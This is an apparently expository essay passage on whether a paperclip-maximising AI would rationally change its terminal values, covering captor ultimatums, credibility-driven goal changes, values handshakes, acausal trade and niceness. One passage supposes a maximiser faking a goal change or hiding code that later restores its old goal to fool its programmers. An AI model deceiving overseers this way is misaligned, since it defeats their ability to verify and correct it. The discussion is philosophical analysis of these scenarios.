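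None of these restraints would do much to protect Jupiter, where nobody produces anything for a maximiser to tax. If people wanted the planet left as it is, and a maximiser that valued every clip equally was certain it could take the planet, they would have to offer it more than the 1.9 × 10³⁰ clips it could make there. If all matter served both uses equally well, they would have to give up more than another Jupiter's worth of matter.

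## Whether a bargain can make it rational to change one's terminal values

A paperclip maximiser that swaps planets with humans still wants only paperclips, but other bargains might require it to stop wanting them. Häggström argues that a maximiser would rarely if ever revise its goal, but he describes an exception in which a more powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems captures the maximiser, reads its goal from its source code and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation instead. If the maximiser refuses, the captor will smash the maximiser and destroy every paperclip it finds. If the maximiser obeys, the captor will create a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as Sweden's Mount Kebnekaise, and maintain it while the two of them protect ecosystems elsewhere.

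The maximiser can judge the offer only by its present goal. Refusing leads to no paperclips and obeying leads to 10¹⁷, so it should rewrite its goal. It can't pretend to do so, because the captor can read its code. The change is a means to more paperclips, as buying a factory might be, and a follower of Hume can call the change rational without calling the old goal or the new one rational.

The captor's offer is small by astronomical standards. At one gram per clip, Jupiter would yield about 19 trillion times as many clips as the heap contains. A maximiser that values every clip equally should refuse if it thinks it has more than one chance in 19 trillion of escaping and converting Jupiter. The ultimatum works only on a captive that is almost certain it can't escape, or on one for which additional clips soon lose their value.

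After the change, the agent should do whatever best preserves ecosystems. If the heap buried a rare alpine meadow, the agent would want to clear it away. The maximiser can foresee this, so it has to rely on the captor to look after the clips. But the captor doesn't care about clips either, and by then it will have what it wanted. A captor that follows causal decision theory may let the heap rust, just as Soares's boxed maximiser would break its promise once it was free. The maximiser should still accept if refusing is certain to leave it with nothing, because any chance of a heap is better than none.

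The agent that sold its cup moulds in December regretted the sale in January. Häggström's agent doesn't regret changing its goal, because it now wants ecosystems protected and the change gave them a protector. This approval doesn't show that the new goal is better, since the rewritten agent would have approved just as much if its captor had wanted staples.

Häggström notes that the ultimatum works on a maximiser that follows causal or evidential decision theory, but apparently not on one that follows functional decision theory. Such an agent considers what would follow from being the sort of agent that gives in. Suppose a maximiser left in peace would make 10²⁰ clips, while one that would give in always receives the ultimatum and ends up with 10¹⁷. If refusing threats gives a maximiser more than one chance in a thousand of being left in peace, it does better as an agent that refuses. However,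 this captor might smash stubborn maximisers anyway, because they use up ecosystems, and in that case refusing would not protect the maximiser.

### Changing a goal to influence others

Captivity is an extreme case. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) describe milder pressures on an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities as broad as a human's. They argue that an agent has reason to change its goal only if it expects the change to serve the goal it already has. Usually, the agent must care how others treat it, and they must be able to at least partly observe what it wants.

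An agent could meet the basic requirement if other agents respond to its goal as well as to its behaviour. If they responded only to its behaviour, it could get the extra clips by acting as the new goal would make it act, without changing its goal.

Promises are an example. Suppose a maximiser will get 10 extra clips if a woman called Alice helps it, and it offers her a reward that will cost it 3 clips. Once she has helped, paying her would leave it with 7 extra clips and cheating would leave it with 10, so it will cheat. Alice foresees this and doesn't help, and the maximiser gets nothing. It could instead visibly change its utility function so that breaking a promise counts as a loss of 4 clips. Cheating would then be worth only 10 − 4 = 6, so it would pay her, and it would end up with 7 extra clips. (The game comes from Miller and colleagues, but the figures are invented.)

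A good reputation might have the same effect, but it is less reliable for a machine that can rewrite itself. After cheating Alice, the machine could regain everyone else's trust by adopting a dislike of cheating, so it would have less to lose from a bad reputation. People would also wonder why it had not adopted that dislike already.

The table shows other changes that could lead to more clips, and how each might backfire.

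| New element in the goal | Intended benefit | How it might backfire |
|---|---|---|
| A strong dislike of giving in to blackmail | Blackmailers look for other victims | The agent may mistake an ordinary demand for payment for blackmail |
| A strong dislike of getting less than 80 per cent of a shared sum | Others let it have 80 per cent | Two agents with this dislike can't agree and get nothing |
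| A strong dislike of green paperclips | Enemies make green paperclips to hurt it | The agent will now try to stop them |

Honesty can also leave an AGI worse off. Miller and colleagues imagine an AGI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and raid the fields if it can't tell which it is. If everyone knows that the AGI might lie, the attacker learns nothing from what it says and always raids. If everyone knows that it can't lie, it will say so when the castle is strong, and the attacker will therefore take silence as a sign of weakness. Suppose the AGI loses 2 clips in a raid and 10 if the castle is destroyed. It then loses 2 clips if it can lie and 5 on average if it can't.

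Miller and colleagues also tell a story in which these pressures make a maximiser safe for humans. Its programmers worry that it will grow powerful enough to turn them into paperclips, and it knows that they won't believe a mere promise. So it gives their wishes as much weight as paperclips, and later gives human flourishing a third of the weight. It also rewrites its code so that they can see what it wants. It no longer wants to overpower everyone by the time it is able to.

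The story depends on the machine expecting a real change to produce more paperclips than a fake one. A maximiser that could fool its programmers would get the same trust without giving up any paperclips. It might even make a real change and hide code that later restored the old goal. Its values would not stop it from cheating, so the programmers in the story are safe only because the machine thinks they are skilled enough that they would probably catch it.

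The pressure to change terminal values would be greatest under fierce competition. Suppose many AGIs with the same technology need the same scarce resources, any slight disadvantage is fatal, and they make no agreement to limit the struggle. Each divides the weight in its utility function between its original goal and whatever makes others treat it well. An AGI that keeps more weight on its original goal than its rivals gets fewer resources and does not survive. The survivors put almost all the weight on influencing one another. Miller and colleagues suggest that they might even end up with nearly the same utility function, though the most useful goal may vary from place to place.

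If these cases work, they refute the every-environment version of the orthogonality thesis, though Miller and colleagues accept that a maximiser with no powerful neighbours would have no reason to change its goal. The cases do little to weaken the no-extra-difficulty version, because an agent that wanted only to protect whales would face the same pressure to seem trustworthy and resist blackmail. A paperclip goal is harder to keep than other goals only where powerful neighbours object to paperclips in particular, as Häggström's captor does.

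### Merging two goals

Two agents could also change their goals together, by merging them. The blogger Scott Alexander calls this a values handshake in *The Hour I First Believed* (2018). He posted the essay on April Fools' Day, and it ends with a half-serious proof of God's existence, but the idea of a merger does not depend on the joke. In his example, an AI built by humans wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and an AI built by aliens in the Andromeda galaxy wants to turn it into thumbtacks. They meet somewhere between the two galaxies.

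The paperclip AI and its rival have good reasons not to fight. Suppose each has an even chance of winning, and a war would destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over. Each can expect 40 per cent of the total from a war (0.5 × 0.8), but would get 50 per cent from an equal split. If the paperclip AI had a 60 per cent chance of winning, it could expect 48 per cent from a war and its rival 32 per cent, so both would do better with any division that gave the paperclip AI between 48 and 68 per cent. Alexander adds that the winner might be too weak to resist a third party, and that the loser might destroy everything out of spite or to carry out a threat.

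The two superintelligences might still fight if they disagreed about the odds. If each thought it had a 65 per cent chance of winning, each would expect 0.52 from a war, and no division could give both that much. Alexander assumes that they can predict the outcome and agree on the odds.

A paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser could both rewrite themselves as a single new agent that cares about paperclips and thumbtacks, instead of dividing the universe. As Alexander sees it, the new agent could put every resource to its best use without negotiating, and no third party could exploit a conflict between the two. Merging would also make broken promises much less of a problem, because neither original agent would remain to gain from breaking them. Each would still need to know that the other had really made the change.

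The simplest goal for the new agent is a weighted sum. If the merger is between a paperclip maximiser and an AI that shares human values, its utility function could be

U = w × clips + (1 − w) × human goods

where w is a number between 0 and 1. (People themselves could not take part fully, since they can't rewrite their own goals.) In the earlier example, Mercury could yield 8 units of clips or 2 of human goods, and Jupiter 3 of clips or 9 of goods. The new agent should use Mercury for clips if 8w is greater than 2(1 − w), which is true when w is above 0.2. It should use Jupiter for human goods if 9(1 − w) is greater than 3w, which is true when w is below 0.75. Any weight between 0.2 and 0.75 therefore leads to 8 units of clips and 9 of goods, the same result as swapping the planets. The two sides could disagree a good deal about the weight without its making any difference.

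The weight matters much more if every kilogram of matter can make either one unit of clips or one unit of human goods. A kilogram then adds w to the total as clips and 1 − w as goods. At a weight of 0.51, the new agent should turn everything into clips, and at 0.49 it should make none. It is indifferent between all divisions only at exactly one half. A weight of 0.6 therefore gives the maximiser all of the matter rather than 60 per cent of it, and the other side would have done better to fight.

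Alexander's new agent tries to make paperclips and thumbtacks "in a 60-40 mix", which is a different goal from a weighted sum. One way to get that mix from interchangeable matter is to add up logarithms:

U = w × log(clips) + (1 − w) × log(human goods)

An agent with this utility function would use a share w of the matter for clips. But it would be more cautious than either of its parents if they valued every unit equally. Offered a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of doubling all its matter and a 40 per cent chance of losing it all, both parents would accept, because the expected amount is 1.2 times what they have. The new agent would refuse, because the logarithm falls without limit as the quantity approaches zero. The economist John Harsanyi proved that, for agents that maximise expected utility, only a weighted sum of the parents' utility functions always respects such agreements between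 them.

Parents of this kind could instead draw lots, giving the new agent a 60 per cent chance of wanting only clips and a 40 per cent chance of wanting only human goods. Each parent would value this as highly as a 60–40 split. Drawing lots would settle the conflict by chance, as a war would, without the destruction. But humans with diminishing returns would much prefer the certain share.

Merging goals also exposes each side to later bargains. In a case from Miller and colleagues, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser both adopt a goal that gives equal weight to clips and tacks. A powerful AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Suppose war would leave them with 30 clips and 30 tacks, while giving in would lead to no clips and 100 tacks. By their shared goal, war is worth 30 and giving in is worth 50, so they give in. The former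 paperclip maximiser now hates paperclips, after two changes that were each rational by the goal it had at the time.

The paperclip maximiser could have protected itself by making the merger conditional on never accepting a further change that led to fewer paperclips. It would then have had to fight the third AI, but by its original standard 30 clips are better than none. A maximiser considering a change of goal should therefore take into account any further changes that the new goal might lead it to accept.

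### Agents that can never meet

Alexander extends the idea to agents in different universes. Suppose one superintelligence wants to protect all sentient beings, and another, in a universe it can never reach, wants paperclips. The maximiser spares a small civilisation in its own universe, and in return the protector turns an uninhabited star into paperclips. They can't communicate, so each predicts what the other would agree to and acts on that prediction. This is called acausal trade.

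Alexander suggests that it would be more efficient for all such agents to adopt an average of their goals, and that every sane superintelligence should join because joining is always better by its own standard. This is too strong, because an agent might give up a great deal and gain almost nothing if others could do little to serve its goal. The trade also could not work with the maximiser in the True Prisoner's Dilemma, which cares only about paperclips in its own universe.

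In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld makes a more careful argument that does not require anyone to predict another universe in detail. He starts with a version of Hofstadter's twenty-player game in which cooperating gives every other player $2 and defecting earns the player $5. Everyone gets $38 if all cooperate and $5 if all defect, but each player earns $5 more by defecting, whatever the others do. Like Hofstadter, Oesterheld thinks players who reason alike should cooperate.

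The likeness need not be perfect. Suppose your cooperation is evidence that raises the probability of each of the other 19 cooperating by d. It is then worth an extra $38 × d to you. If d is more than about 13 percentage points, that exceeds the $5 you give up.

Oesterheld applies this to distant agents roughly as follows:

1. The universe, or a collection of universes, is probably so large that it contains a vast number of agents, some of whom think about such choices much as you do.
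2. Many of them have different values from yours, and you can sometimes help those values at little cost to your own.
3. If you decide to help, that is evidence that agents who reason as you do will also help values other than their own, including yours.
4. So, if you care about what happens in those distant places, helping can be the better choice by your own values.

He illustrates this with someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. She can reduce it slightly further, or do much more for distant agents who value art, science and happy lives. Elsewhere, an art lover lives in a world full of interesting things and neglected suffering. If the two reason alike, each has grounds to give up a small gain in what they value and do much more for what the other values.

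The third step depends on correlated decisions. Humans needed a correlation of more than 0.5 to justify cooperating with a single maximiser in the True Prisoner's Dilemma, but with a huge number of agents, a tiny correlation with each may be enough. In Oesterheld's example, your cooperation raises the probability that each of a billion agents cooperates by 1 percentage point, so you can expect 10 million more of them to do so. If each one's help were worth a millionth of what you gave up, you would get back ten times what you gave up.

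A causal decision theorist rejects this step because your choice has no effect on distant agents. Oesterheld acknowledges that philosophers who specialise in decision theory are especially likely to favour the causal view, though he finds the arguments against it stronger. Advance commitment doesn't settle the dispute. Someone who expected Hofstadter's organisers to copy her tonight could commit herself to cooperating beforehand, and so cause her copies to cooperate tomorrow, but she can't influence strangers who already exist beyond her reach.

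Critics of evidential reasoning also point out that correlations can mislead. Suppose 90 per cent of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses, compared with 10 per cent of those who don't. A gene causes both the abscesses and the urge to chew, and gum protects against the abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89 per cent of chewers die, compared with 99 per cent of non-chewers. Among people without it, 8 per cent of chewers die, compared with 11 per cent of non-chewers. It would be foolish to give up gum to avoid evidence of having the gene.

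Oesterheld answers that the correlation in this case comes from a gene, whereas the correlation between cooperators comes from the similarity of their reasoning. Several decision theories allow an agent to chew the gum and still cooperate with copies of itself. He adds that the gene probably works by making people crave gum, so someone who chews because she has read the research learns little about her genes. These replies show that a person can accept his argument without giving up gum, but not that a causal decision theorist is wrong to ignore both kinds of correlation.

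Even if correlated decisions matter, they may link only agents who are nearly identical and so already want the same things. Oesterheld replies that agents with many different values can make decisions in the same way, as the orthogonality thesis suggests. But two agents who both weigh evidence from their own choices may still disagree about how similar they are, whether other universes exist and whether this argument is sound. We have no measurements of how strongly such agents' choices correlate, and the figure of 1 per cent is only an illustration.

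*Who's afraid of acausal trades* raises the different difficulty that countless distant agents might want different favours. Critics answered Pascal's wager in a similar way, by arguing that many possible gods might reward different beliefs. Oesterheld avoids having to choose one agent by recommending that all the cooperators act on the same weighted sum of their utility functions, with weights that give everyone equal gains from the compromise. According to a comment in *Acausal normalcy*, it follows that a person's own values should affect what they do only slightly, since they are one sample among countless others. Paperclips would count for very little in such a sum unless many distant agents wanted them, and nobody has good evidence about whether they do.

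Oesterheld writes that agents should "effectively adopt" the weighted sum as a new utility function. This differs from a values handshake, in which agents rewrite their goals. Someone who accepts his argument can keep her original goal unchanged and maximise the sum as a policy for achieving it. If she later became convinced that the correlations were negligible, she should drop the policy, whereas an agent that had merged its goal with another's would have no such reason to change back.

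### Giving weight to what others want

A maximiser that cooperates with distant agents or makes peace with near ones does so to get more paperclips. Carlsmith (2024), in *Being nicer than Clippy*, contrasts this with niceness, meaning giving some weight to what others want for its own sake. If aliens don't want to die, a nice person treats that as a reason not to kill them, even if killing them would be safe and profitable. Cooperation for gain works best between agents of roughly comparable power. An agent that becomes much stronger than the others may no longer gain by holding back, though it would still have a reason to if it were nice.

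Carlsmith imagines a human sect whose members obey the law, treat everyone well and spend most of their money on paperclips, which they stack in their gardens and garages. He thinks a liberal society should leave them alone, as it does stamp collectors. He then supposes they grow rich by honest work until they control most of the future's resources, while everyone else still has ample room to live as they please. He would consider it a catastrophic waste if nearly all reachable matter were turned into paperclips, but he thinks this would differ morally from a maximiser killing people and taking their property.

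Carlsmith thinks niceness should stop short of adopting other agents' preferences as our own. He also rejects the view that morality consists only in satisfying everyone's preferences, partly because some of them are sadistic. Niceness also involves more than giving other agents' values a small weight in a sum. If all matter were equally suited to making paperclips and human goods, an agent that gave paperclips a weight of 0.1 and human goods 0.9 would make no paperclips, and might take a harmless maximiser's last box of them for raw material. Much of what Carlsmith has in mind is respect for boundaries, which would lead an agent to leave the box alone.

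An owner of Jupiter who has no use for it, and knows that nobody else minds, may have a reason to let a maximiser turn it into paperclips without payment, simply because the maximiser wants to. Parfit would accept this more readily if the maximiser enjoyed the result or suffered when refused. Carlsmith is open to treating even machines without feelings with some tolerance and respect, though he is unsure where to draw the line.

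A values handshake could lead an agent that bargains only for its own ends to care about others' goals for their own sake. A paperclip maximiser would merge with an AI that shared human values in order to get more paperclips, but the merged agent would want human goods too. If humans later lost all power to bargain, it would still have reason to use Jupiter for their homes and energy, whereas a maximiser that had only signed a treaty giving them Jupiter might take it back.
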